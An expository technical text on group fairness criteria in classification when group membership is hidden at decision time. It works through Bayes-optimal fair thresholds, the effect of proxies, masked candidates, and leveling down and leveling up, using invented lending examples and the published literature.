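# Group fairness rules when group membership is hidden at decision time

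## Background: fairness criteria and hidden group membership

Group fairness requirements are statistical limits on how far the results of decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a university place, may differ between groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. Most methods for meeting these requirements rely on complete records of who belongs to which group, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out. Many decision-makers have no such records when they decide, or are not allowed to use them. They then have to treat groups equally on average without knowing which group any particular applicant belongs to.

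### A selection problem

Each applicant has features x, such as income, work history or exam results; a group label S, called the sensitive attribute; and a true label Y, which is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. "Qualified" means achieving the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as repaying the loan or finishing the degree. Y is unknown at decision time, so a statistical model uses past cases to estimate η(x), the probability that a person with features x is qualified. A threshold c then converts this probability into a yes or no decision.

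The threshold comes from comparing the expected costs of selecting and refusing a person. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) assigns a cost of c to each unqualified person selected and 1 − c to each qualified person refused. Selecting someone therefore has an expected cost of c(1 − η), and refusing them has an expected cost of (1 − c)η. Selection has the lower expected cost exactly when η is greater than c. If η is the true probability that the person is qualified, no rule has a lower expected cost, so the literature calls this rule Bayes-optimal.

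*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the example of a US credit-score cutoff of 620, which is common for prime-rate loans and corresponds to an 82% chance that the borrower does not default on any account. A lender who breaks even at that cutoff has c = 0.82, so each default costs the lender about four and a half times as much as missing a good loan.

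A group's selection rate is the share of its members that a rule selects. The three fairness criteria below compare selection rates between groups and differ only in which members of each group they count.

### Three criteria and a tolerance

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The bank lends to 50 men, of whom 45 repay, and to 30 women, of whom 24 repay.

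| Criterion | Applicants counted | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 points |
| Equal opportunity | those who would repay (Y = 1) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 15 points |
| Predictive equality | those who would default (Y = 0) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 2.5 points |

Demographic parity requires that P(selected | S = 1) = P(selected | S = 0). The bank could satisfy it by lending to 40 men and 40 women. Its best-known weakness is that it doesn't restrict which 40 the bank chooses from each group. The bank might choose 40 men who will all repay and pick the 40 women at random, of whom about 16 will repay. Parity would hold exactly, but a creditworthy man would have a 67% chance of a loan and a creditworthy woman 40%. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), who call the criterion statistical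 parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*, worried about a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks the wrong members of a group to build up a bad track record for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro also object that a bank that could foresee every default would lend to 60 men and 40 women, which demographic parity would forbid.

Hardt and colleagues instead propose equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among qualified people: P(selected | Y = 1, S = 1) = P(selected | Y = 1, S = 0). If the bank keeps lending to 75% of the men who would repay, it must lend to 30 of the 40 women who would. The bank with perfect foresight meets this criterion because it lends to everyone who would repay in both groups. But the criterion depends on Y, and Hardt and colleagues warn that the records of who turned out to be qualified can be unreliable or biased. Any such faults in the records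 carry over to the criterion.

Predictive equality makes the same comparison among unqualified people: P(selected | Y = 0, S = 1) = P(selected | Y = 0, S = 0). The bank in the example misses it by one male defaulter. The criterion seems odd in lending, since few people would argue for equal access to loans among future defaulters. It makes more sense for pretrial detention, which *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines. There, "selected" means jailed, and Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Predictive equality then requires that defendants who would not commit a violent crime be mistakenly jailed at the same rate in each racial group.

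The rate that a criterion compares across groups is its target rate. The advantaged group is the one with the higher target rate before the requirement applies. In the example, that group is men under all three criteria. The word "advantaged" fits only where selection is a benefit, so it doesn't fit the detention case, where a high rate is a burden.

Requiring exact equality can make a classifier less accurate, and nobody can guarantee exact equality from finite data. Practitioners therefore set a tolerance δ, the largest gap in target rates that they will accept, with δ = 0 meaning exact parity. With δ = 0.05, the bank passes predictive equality and fails the other two criteria. With δ = 0.15, it also passes equal opportunity. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a version that divides one rate by the other. The women's selection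 rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold that some fairness researchers have adopted from the legal literature.

### What the decision-maker knows about groups

An attribute-aware rule takes S as an input alongside x, so it can apply one threshold to men and another to women. Yang, Chang and Chen cite clinical medicine as a field where this may be justified, because genetic risk and the course of a disease can differ between populations.

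An attribute-blind rule uses only x, so two people with the same x get the same decision whatever their group. Its designers may still have used S to build it. Song and colleagues define the blind setting as one where S is available in training but not at prediction. For example, a bank might hold group labels for past customers, measure the gap on their files, adjust the rule until the gap falls within δ, and then deploy a rule that does not take S as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such a procedure a "disparate learning process", or, more plainly, training-only use of S.

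In other cases the labels are missing throughout, for some people or for all of them. Wang and colleagues cite Meta, where only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles. Without labels, nobody can directly measure or close the gap, so people often guess each person's group from x. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equality between the guessed groups does not guarantee equality between the real ones.

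Guessing applicants' groups from their neighbourhoods can hide a large gap in lending rates. In an invented example, four neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each, of whom 90, 60, 40 and 10 belong to group A and the rest to group B. Guessing by majority assigns everyone in the first two neighbourhoods to A and everyone in the last two to B. A bank that lends to everyone in the first and third neighbourhoods, and to nobody else, serves exactly half of each guessed group. But it lends to 130 of the 200 actual members of A (65%) and 70 of the 200 actual members of B (35%).

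S is often hidden at decision time because the law requires it. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, tells lenders in its compliance manual not to ask credit applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions such as monitoring for compliance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also bars lenders from considering these characteristics, unless another law permits or requires it. In other cases, the organisation never collected the information, or the applicant declined to give it. Wang and colleagues mention people who withhold their gender when they apply for jobs in a field dominated by the other sex, because they fear discrimination. Under US credit rules, a lender may not hold an applicant's refusal to give such information against them.

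These reasons affect fairness work differently. A bank that is banned from using S in decisions may still have records of past customers labelled with S, which are enough to measure a gap. If the bank is not allowed to collect S at all, or if most applicants decline to state it, measuring the gap becomes harder or impossible.

### Why deleting the attribute does not equalise outcomes

Researchers widely agree that removing the sensitive attribute S from the inputs, which they call "fairness through unawareness", does not prevent discrimination. The remaining features can include proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about S. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of names on a CV, which can be revealing on their own, and browsing history, which can reveal gender even when no single item does. Dwork and colleagues observe that deleting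 the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had predicted which men were gay from their male friends' stated preferences. Redlining is a well-known case, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or people of color.

Redlining suggests somebody reconstructing S on purpose. Nobody needs to. A group's selection rate is the average of the rule's decisions over that group's own mix of features:

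selection rate of group s = Σₓ P(x | S = s) · f(x),

where f(x) is 1 if the rule selects people with features x and 0 if it refuses them. A blind rule applies the same f to both groups, but the weights P(x | S = s) differ whenever the groups differ in their features, and unequal weights usually give unequal rates. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley built an artificial hiring dataset with exactly this property. Past hiring in it depended on work experience and nothing else, and women had about 5 years of experience on average against 11 for men. A model that learns from these data without the applicants' sex still hires men at a much higher rate.

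Real data show the same pattern. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and applied the same cutoff to every race. Among borrowers who would not have defaulted, Black borrowers were much less likely to clear the cutoff than white or Asian borrowers. The single cutoff kept 99.3% of the profit that the lender could have made with a separate profit-maximising cutoff for each race, but it did very little for Black borrowers who would not have defaulted. If the other data had encoded race completely, a rule that did not use race directly could have matched the profit-maximising rule exactly.

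The most widely discussed example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of violent crime. It uses more than 100 factors, and race is not one of them. Yet among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues take this finding as their starting point.

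Deleting S is enough to guarantee demographic parity only when x carries no information about S. Both groups then have the same distribution of features, so every blind rule selects them at equal rates. Real features rarely meet this condition. When features differ between groups, a blind rule can select the groups at different rates, and it can close that gap only by using the same correlation between x and S that created it.

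### Blindness as procedure, parity as outcome

Blindness and parity are thus separate requirements, which Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley call treatment parity and impact parity. An auditor can check treatment parity by reading the list of a rule's inputs. To check impact parity, the auditor has to count outcomes in each group, which requires knowing S even if the rule does not use it.

A legal system can require equal treatment without requiring equal results. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects (disparate-impact liability). The Bureau's rule to that effect applies from 21 July 2026. A voluntary policy, or a law in another field, may still require equal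 results.

In the difficult case, the rule must not use S as an input, yet its target rates must lie within δ of each other across the groups that S defines. The standard attempt to meet both requirements is to use S only in training. This assumes that consulting S while building a rule is acceptable where consulting it in each decision would not be. Lipton and colleagues doubt that assumption and argue that a rule can still amount to disparate treatment in law even if it does not take S as an input.

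Adding the parity requirement changes some people's decisions, but a rule without S cannot target those changes by group. It can only apply a stricter standard to people whose features are more common among men, and some of those people are women. In the artificial hiring data, applicants also had a recorded hair length, which had played no part in past hiring. When Lipton and colleagues required a blind rule to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, it began to favour long hair. The rule rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

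The hiring rates of men and women had become nearly equal, so checking only group averages would have revealed little disparity. The averages do not show how often such reversals of individual decisions happen in real data, or whether the disadvantaged group as a whole benefits. The question is whose decisions change when a law or policy requires parity from a rule that has no access to group membership.

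## Theory: the best fair rule with and without group membership

Many rules can bring the gap between groups within δ. A bank that lent by lottery would satisfy all three criteria but would lose a lot of money. Theorists therefore look for the rule that meets the requirement at the lowest expected cost. Yang, Chang and Chen use this rule as their benchmark because its effects on people come from the fairness requirement, not from a small dataset or a poor algorithm.

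### The cost of each selection

Selecting a person with features x, instead of refusing them, saves η(x) − c on average, the difference between the two expected costs. If the bank refused everyone, its expected cost per applicant would be (1 − c)P(Y = 1). The expected cost of a rule f is that amount less the savings from its selections:

R(f) = (1 − c)P(Y = 1) − Σₓ P(x) f(x) (η(x) − c).

With c = 0.6, lending to someone with an 80% chance of repaying lowers the expected loss by 0.2, while lending to someone with a 50% chance raises it by 0.1. The rule "select if η exceeds c" therefore selects everyone whose selection lowers the loss. Reversing one of its decisions raises the loss by the distance between η and c, so reversing decisions close to the threshold raises it least.

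### The effect of each selection on the gap

Under demographic parity, the gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates:

D(f) = Σₓ f(x) [P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)].

By Bayes' theorem, P(x | S = s) equals P(x)P(S = s | x)/P(S = s). Substituting this gives

D(f) = Σₓ P(x) f(x) ν(x), where ν(x) = P(S = 1 | x)/P(S = 1) − P(S = 0 | x)/P(S = 0).

The term ν(x) measures how much the gap grows when the rule selects people with features x. It is positive when those features are more common in group 1 and negative when they are more common in group 0. From here on, S = 1 is the advantaged group.

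The bank now has two quantities to weigh for every profile, the saving η − c and the contribution ν to the gap. A multiplier λ puts them on the same scale by charging a price for each unit of gap. The bank then minimises

R(f) + λD(f) = (1 − c)P(Y = 1) − Σₓ P(x) f(x) [η(x) − c − λν(x)].

Each profile has its own term in this sum, so the bank can decide profile by profile. It should select exactly those people for whom the bracket is positive:

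select if η(x) > c + λν(x).

Suppose f minimises R + λD for some λ > 0, and its gap D(f) is exactly δ. Then no rule with a gap of at most δ has a lower R. For any such rule g, R(f) + λD(f) ≤ R(g) + λD(g), because f minimises the combined total. Since λD(g) ≤ λδ = λD(f), it follows that R(f) ≤ R(g).

To find λ, the bank can start at λ = 0 and increase it until the gap falls to δ. This works because raising λ can only remove selections where ν is positive and add selections where ν is negative, and both changes shrink the gap. If the gap is already within δ at λ = 0, no decisions change. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the gap never grows as λ increases, and that the error rate never falls as λ moves away from zero. They assume that η and the correction vary continuously.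 When many applicants share the same features, a small change in λ can make the gap jump past δ, and the best rule then has to select at random among applicants exactly on the threshold.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma identifies the test that detects the most real effects for a fixed rate of false alarms. The fair-lending problem has the same structure, since it seeks the rule with the largest savings for a fixed gap.

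### The correction when the rule can read S

An attribute-aware rule knows each applicant's group, so P(S = 1 | x, s) is either 1 or 0 and one of the two terms in ν disappears. What remains is 1/P(S = 1) for members of group 1 and −1/P(S = 0) for members of group 0. The estimate of being qualified can also use S, so it becomes η(x, s). The rule for demographic parity is then a pair of fixed thresholds:

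- for group 1, select if η(x, 1) > c + λ/P(S = 1);
- for group 0, select if η(x, 0) > c − λ/P(S = 0).

In an invented pool of 100 men and 100 women, the men's chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and the women's between 0 and 0.8, so 60 men and 40 women would repay. With c = 0.6, the bank lends to 50% of the men and 25% of the women. Because the groups are equally large, the thresholds become 0.6 + 2λ for men and 0.6 − 2λ for women, and the gap in lending rates is 0.25 − 5λ. The gap is zero at λ = 0.05, where the bank applies a threshold of 0.70 to men and 0.50 to women and lends to 37.5% of each group.

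If 80% of the applicants were men, the men's threshold would rise by λ/0.8 and the women's would fall by λ/0.2, which is four times as far. One extra loan raises a small group's lending rate more than a large group's, so the best fair rule changes the small group's threshold more to close the gap.

The other two criteria count only some members of each group, so ν changes. Under equal opportunity, selecting a person raises the group's target rate only if that person is qualified, which happens with probability η. The correction therefore gains a factor of η, and its denominator becomes the share of all applicants who are both in the group and qualified. Predictive equality instead uses 1 − η and the share who are in the group and unqualified. The table gives each correction, with a plus sign for group 1 and a minus sign for group 0, and the thresholds that produce exact parity in the invented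 pool.

| Criterion | ν in the aware rule | Men's threshold | Women's threshold | Target rates before (men, women) | Target rate after (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ±1/P(S = s) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 50%, 25% | 37.5% |
| Equal opportunity | ±η/P(S = s, Y = 1) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 67%, 44% | 58% |
| Predictive equality | ±(1 − η)/P(S = s, Y = 0) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 25%, 12.5% | 18% |

Although η appears in the last two corrections, each group has a single threshold. For men under equal opportunity, the condition η > c + λη/P(S = 1, Y = 1) rearranges to η > c/(1 − λ/P(S = 1, Y = 1)), and the right-hand side is the same for every man. Each criterion has its own value of λ.

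*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) points out that demographic parity has a practical advantage because its gap depends only on features and group membership. A bank can therefore check and enforce demographic parity using recent applicants whose loans have not yet matured. The corrections for the other two criteria contain Y, so the bank needs past outcomes to compute them.

### Where the formula comes from and how far it extends

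By 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues had shown that group-specific thresholds are optimal under exact parity, but they did not give the thresholds explicitly. *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) showed that, in general, the best rule compares η with a threshold that can vary with the applicant's features. An earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), covers rules with and without access to S, under both exact and approximate parity. Menon and Williamson treat each decision as a guess at the applicant's group, so the designer wants decisions that predict Y well and S poorly. For example, if men get loans more often than women, guessing that someone who got a loan is a man does better than chance, and the gap in selection rates measures how much better.

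Later work filled in the remaining cases. In 2019 Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues gave a constructive expression for the group thresholds under equal opportunity. Zeng and colleagues added predictive equality and covered any tolerance δ. They count both kinds of error equally, so c is 1/2, and their multiplier is twice the λ used here. Their general theorem gives the correct thresholds for demographic parity, but the corollary that states them explicitly omits a factor of 2. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) include the factor in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. They also bound λ, because a large enough λ pushes the thresholds to 0 and 1, so the rule selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

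Most of this theory assumes two groups. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extend it to several attributes by treating every combination, such as Black women or white men, as a group of its own. Checking each attribute separately can miss large gaps. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from each of four groups and hires every white man and every Black woman, but no one else. It has hired half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants, and still shut out two groups completely. With many groups, the blind rule for demographic parity becomes

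select if η(x) > c + Σₘ λₘ [P(S = m | x)/P(S = m) − 1].

Each group m has its own multiplier. The bracket is positive when the group is over-represented among people with features x and negative when it is under-represented. Yang, Huang and Chang obtain similar formulas for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups, and for requirements that limit the ratio of two rates instead of their difference.

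Some decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as refusing a loan, granting a small one or granting a large one. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best blind rule scores each outcome and picks the one with the highest score. For demographic parity, the score is the outcome's probability plus a correction built from the same ratio P(S = m | x)/P(S = m), with a separate multiplier for each pair of outcome and group. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) covers classifiers that return a shortlist of possible labels. Their threshold has one part that controls the average length of the shortlist and another, specific to each label and group, that enforces parity.

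A decision-maker may also want to meet several criteria at once, but some combinations can be met exactly only in special cases. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) therefore uses a separate tolerance for each criterion. It studies aware rules and builds on an earlier result that group-specific thresholds remain optimal for a broad family of such requirements.

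In all these extensions, the selection threshold is still a base level plus a correction for group membership. This makes the tolerance easy to change later. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, imagine a company whose regulator tightens the guidelines some months after launch. If its rule has this form, the company can keep its model of η and change only the thresholds.

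### Who gains and who loses under an aware rule

Yang, Chang and Chen use the formula to work out how an aware rule affects each group. Their results hold for all three criteria and, apart from a continuity assumption, do not depend on how features are distributed.

They first prove that, in the aware setting, the advantaged group's threshold can only rise and the disadvantaged group's can only fall. This is because ν is never negative for group 1 and never positive for group 0, whatever a person's other features, and closing a gap that favours group 1 takes a positive λ. In the invented pool, therefore, no woman loses a loan because of the parity requirement and no man gains one.

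Under the best aware rule, the advantaged group only loses selections, so its target rate cannot rise, and the disadvantaged group only gains them, so its target rate cannot fall. Leveling down, in which the target rates of both groups fall, therefore cannot happen.

The requirement changes decisions only for people nearest the original threshold. As each group's threshold moves, the rule drops men in ascending order of η and adds women in descending order. Of the 100 women, it helps only the 12 or 13 with chances between 0.50 and 0.60, because women above that range would have had loans anyway and women below it still get none.

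A smaller δ requires a larger λ, which moves both thresholds further from c. Yang, Chang and Chen prove that tightening the tolerance never reverses either group's shift. The table shows this for demographic parity in the invented pool. In the table, precision is the share of a group's selected members who are qualified.

| Tolerance δ | Thresholds (men, women) | Men selected | Women selected | Men's precision | Women's precision |
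|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0.60, 0.60 | 50% | 25% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 0.66, 0.54 | 42.5% | 32.5% | 83% | 67% |
| 0 | 0.70, 0.50 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 85% | 65% |

Each further point of parity costs the bank more than the one before, because the bank has to reverse decisions on applicants whose chances are further from c. Among 10,000 applicants with the same mix of chances, closing the first 15 points of the gap would cost 22.5 units, on a scale where one default costs 0.6 and one missed good loan costs 0.4. Closing the last 10 points would cost another 40. Menon and Williamson prove that this cost curve is always convex, and Zeng and colleagues prove it for a wider class of criteria. The multiplier λ is the slope of the curve, so a bank can read it as the added cost of a little more parity.

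### Why precision moves the other way

The table also shows men's precision rising from 80% to 85% while women's falls from 70% to 65%. Yang, Chang and Chen prove that precision under an aware rule always moves in these directions, if it moves at all. The men who lose their loans were the least likely to repay of the men the bank used to select, so the average chance of repayment among the remaining men goes up. The women who gain loans are less likely to repay than any of the women the bank already selected, so the women's average goes down.

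Lower precision can hurt the women the requirement was meant to help. Yang, Chang and Chen give the example of a borrower who defaults and damages her credit score. In the invented pool, the extra loans go to women whose chances of repaying average 55%, so about seven will repay and between five and six will default.

Whether such a loan is good for the borrower depends on how much repaying would help her and how much defaulting would hurt her, which the bank's c does not measure. If a default hurts her as much as a successful loan helps her, she benefits on average whenever her chance of repaying is above 50%, which is true for all of the extra loans. If a default hurts twice as much, she needs a chance of at least 67%, which is true for none of them. The theorem on target rates counts every selection as a gain. That is much less reasonable for a mortgage than for a job interview, which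 takes up an afternoon of an unsuitable candidate's time.

A second harm falls on women as a group. In the invented pool, the requirement lowers the default rate among male borrowers from 20% to 15% and raises it among female borrowers from 30% to 35%. The gap doubles, although no applicant's chance of repaying has changed. Yang, Chang and Chen warn that more defaults can make the disadvantaged group look riskier. A lender who later compares default rates among past borrowers could mistake the effect of its own thresholds for a fact about women. This is a milder version of the bad track record that Dwork and colleagues feared from a malicious firm, and it arises even though the bank chooses the best-qualified women available.

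Men's record improves because the bank now refuses 12 or 13 men it would have accepted before, about eight of whom would have repaid. Yang, Chang and Chen note that this raises concerns about "reverse discrimination".

All of this assumes that η is the true probability of being qualified. If the bank's records understated every woman's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, women with estimated chances between 0.50 and 0.60 would have true chances between 0.60 and 0.70. They would meet the bank's original standard, and lending to them would correct a mistake.

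### What changes when S disappears

A blind rule still has the form "select if η(x) > c + λν(x)", but it can no longer look up which of the two corrections applies to an applicant. The correction becomes an average of the two, weighted by the mix of groups among people with the same features:

ν(x) = P(S = 1 | x) · [1/P(S = 1)] + P(S = 0 | x) · [−1/P(S = 0)].

The probability of being qualified, η(x), also becomes an average over the men and women who share the profile x. As Yang, Chang and Chen observe, the group with the advantage may therefore differ between the unconstrained blind rule and the unconstrained aware rule.

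With equally large groups, c = 0.6 and λ = 0.05, the threshold for demographic parity depends on a profile's mix as follows.

| Share of men among people with the profile | ν(x) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 20% | −1.2 | 0.54 |
| 0% | −2 | 0.50 |

The top and bottom rows match the aware thresholds because those profiles completely reveal a person's sex. In the rows between, the correction shrinks as the profile becomes less informative. Yang, Chang and Chen call a profile advantaged-like if the requirement raises its threshold and disadvantaged-like if it lowers it. To compute ν, the designer has to estimate P(S = 1 | x), the chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1. The deployed rule doesn't use an applicant's sex, but the threshold it applies to her depends on how strongly her profile suggests that she is male.

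When the groups differ in size, a profile can be disadvantaged-like even if most of the people who have it belong to the advantaged group. For demographic parity, the correction simplifies to

ν(x) = [P(S = 1 | x) − P(S = 1)] / [P(S = 1)P(S = 0)],

which matches Menon and Williamson's version up to a constant factor. What counts is whether men are commoner among people with the profile than among applicants as a whole. Suppose women make up 10% of all applicants to an engineering firm but 20% of those with a certain degree. The firm would lower its threshold for people with that degree, and 80% of the people who then face the easier standard would be men.

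The choice of criterion can also decide which way a profile's threshold moves, which never happens under an aware rule. Suppose 20 of the 100 men and 15 of the 100 women in a pool share a profile, and 12 people of each sex with that profile would repay. The profile is commoner among men, so demographic parity raises its threshold. But if 60 men and 40 women in the whole pool would repay, the profile covers 20% of the creditworthy men and 30% of the creditworthy women. Equal opportunity makes the comparison among creditworthy people only, with

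ν(x) = P(S = 1, Y = 1 | x)/P(S = 1, Y = 1) − P(S = 0, Y = 1 | x)/P(S = 0, Y = 1),

and it lowers the threshold for the same people. Predictive equality puts Y = 0 in place of Y = 1.

A blind rule therefore cannot guarantee that women only gain and men only lose, and Yang, Chang and Chen prove that the target rates of both groups can move in the same direction. For example, suppose a woman has a 63% chance of repaying, and 80% of the applicants with her profile are men, who have the same chance. Without a fairness requirement, the threshold is 0.60 and she gets the loan. An aware rule would lower her threshold to 0.50 to help close the gap. At the same λ, a blind rule would raise it to 0.66, and the bank would refuse her.

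## Theory: who gains and who loses when membership is hidden

The woman with a 63% chance of repaying loses her loan because most people with her profile are men. Other women in the same pool gain loans because few men share their profiles, and those men gain loans too. Whether women end up with more loans overall depends on how many women have each kind of profile. Yang, Chang and Chen identify pools in which both groups must lose and pools in which both must gain.

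### Masked candidates

A profile is neither advantaged-like nor disadvantaged-like if λν(x) is zero, which leaves its threshold at c. Yang, Chang and Chen call such profiles neutral. When a demographic parity requirement changes the rule, the neutral profiles are those equally common in both groups.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) interprets the correction for equal opportunity as a guess about group membership. The correction's sign is the best available prediction of a person's group, and its size reflects how certain that prediction is. When both groups share a profile, the prediction is wrong for some of the people who have it. Yang, Chang and Chen use the term "masked candidates" for people whose features look typical of one group but who belong to the other. The woman who loses her loan is one of them. She faces the stricter standard aimed at men, while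 a man whose profile is typical of women gets the easier one.

Masked candidates can be the majority within a profile. For example, the men with the disadvantaged-like engineering degree are masked candidates, and they outnumber the women who hold it four to one.

### The order in which decisions change

Suppose the bank starts at λ = 0 and raises λ gradually. It drops people with an advantaged-like profile when λν(x) grows as large as η(x) − c. It admits people with a disadvantaged-like profile when their falling threshold passes below η(x). Both changes happen when λ passes the same ratio:

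ζ(x) = (η(x) − c)/ν(x).

The size of the numerator is how much the bank loses by reversing one decision, and the size of the denominator is how much that reversal closes the gap. So ζ measures the bank's loss per unit of gap closed, and the bank starts with the changes where this loss is smallest. The loss per unit can be small because the person is close to the original threshold or because the profile is much more common in one group. If ζ is negative, the decision never changes, since the bank already refuses a profile more typical of the advantaged group or already selects one more typical of the disadvantaged group.

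Under demographic parity, a group's selection rate changes by the share of its members in the added profiles minus the share in the dropped profiles. The disadvantaged group loses whenever more of its members are in the dropped profiles than in the added ones.

### Leveling down and leveling up

The following example is invented, not taken from Yang, Chang and Chen. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, c is 0.5, and the requirement is demographic parity. Applicants fall into four profiles, and within each profile the members of A and B have the same chance of repaying. The table describes two pools with the same people in each profile but different chances of repaying. In the long-shot pool, applicants in profiles 3 and 4 almost never repay. In the near-miss pool, their chances are only a little below the threshold.

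| Profile | A members | B members | ν | η, long-shot | ζ, long-shot | η, near-miss | ζ, near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | −1.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

In both pools, the bank begins by lending to everyone in profiles 1 and 2, which is 70% of A and 20% of B.

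In the long-shot pool with a tolerance of 0.30, the bank has to close 20 points of a 50-point gap. Profile 2 has the lowest positive ζ, and refusing everyone in it brings the rates to 40% for A and 10% for B, a gap exactly equal to the tolerance. The result is leveling down, because thirty members of A and ten members of B lose their loans and nobody in either group gains one.

Qualified members of B lose heavily. Of the 18 or 19 who would repay, the bank used to lend to 14 or 15 and now lends to nine, so their chance of a loan drops from 78% to 49%.

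A bank that could see membership would refuse 20 of the 30 members of A in profile 2 and leave its decisions for B unchanged, giving rates of 50% and 20%. Each refusal loses the bank 0.05, the distance between η and c, so it loses 1.0 under the aware rule and 2.0 under the blind rule. The blind bank needs twice as many refusals because it also refuses members of B, and each of those refusals widens the gap again.

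How much B loses depends on how informative the profile is about group membership. If a dropped profile contains a share a of group A and a smaller share b of group B, B's rate falls by b/(a − b) points for each point of gap closed. That is half a point for profile 2, and it would be two points for a profile containing 6% of A and 4% of B. Dropping weak proxies therefore lowers B's rate the most per point of gap closed. It also tends to be expensive for the bank, because ν is small, so the best rule drops such a profile early only if its applicants are very close to the threshold.

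In the near-miss pool, the bank loses least by admitting profile 3. With a tolerance of 0.20, it admits all 50 people in that profile, which brings the rates to 80% for A and 60% for B. This is leveling up, because the gap narrows while both rates rise. The ten masked members of A in profile 3 get loans because of a requirement meant to help B. A bank that could see group membership would admit only 30 more members of B, leaving A at 70% and raising B to 50%.

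| Pool | Rule | A selected | B selected | A's precision | B's precision | Cost of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-shot | before the requirement | 70% | 20% | 75% | 73% | – |
| Long-shot, δ = 0.30 | blind | 40% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Long-shot, δ = 0.30 | aware | 50% | 20% | 83% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Near-miss | before the requirement | 70% | 20% | 93% | 93% | – |
| Near-miss, δ = 0.20 | blind | 80% | 60% | 87% | 61% | 2.5 |
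| Near-miss, δ = 0.20 | aware | 70% | 50% | 93% | 64% | 1.5 |

Group B does better under the blind rule than under the aware rule in the near-miss pool, and worse in the long-shot pool. The groups have the same mix of profiles in both pools, but the results differ because the pools differ in who is close to the threshold.

### When both groups must move together

Yang, Chang and Chen give two "separation conditions" that guarantee both target rates move in the same direction. Both rates fall or stay the same if the largest ζ among advantaged-like profiles is no greater than the smallest ζ among disadvantaged-like profiles. Both rise or stay the same if the largest ζ among disadvantaged-like profiles is below the smallest ζ among advantaged-like profiles. Each pool meets one of these conditions, since the relevant values are 0.333 and 0.375 in the long-shot pool and 0.225 and 0.375 in the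 near-miss pool.

This works because, under the leveling-down condition, the bank drops every advantaged-like profile as λ rises before it accepts any refused disadvantaged-like one. Once it has dropped them all, the gap can no longer favour group A. The bank must therefore have met its tolerance by then, when its only changes were new refusals. The same argument in reverse covers leveling up. The reasoning holds for all three fairness criteria, with the matching ν.

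These conditions are very strict. If group A is ahead at the start, the bank must be selecting at least one advantaged-like profile, and ζ is positive for that profile. The leveling-down condition then requires ζ to be positive for every disadvantaged-like profile too, which means the bank is refusing all of them at the start. By the same reasoning, the leveling-up condition requires the bank to be selecting every advantaged-like profile at the start.

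Exact parity (δ = 0) therefore has drastic results under either condition. The blind bank refuses all 200 applicants in the long-shot pool, at a cost of 22, and lends to all 200 in the near-miss pool, at a cost of 11.5. An aware bank would reach exact parity by lending to 20% of each group in the long-shot pool, at a cost of 9.5, and to 70% of each in the near-miss pool, at a cost of 3.5.

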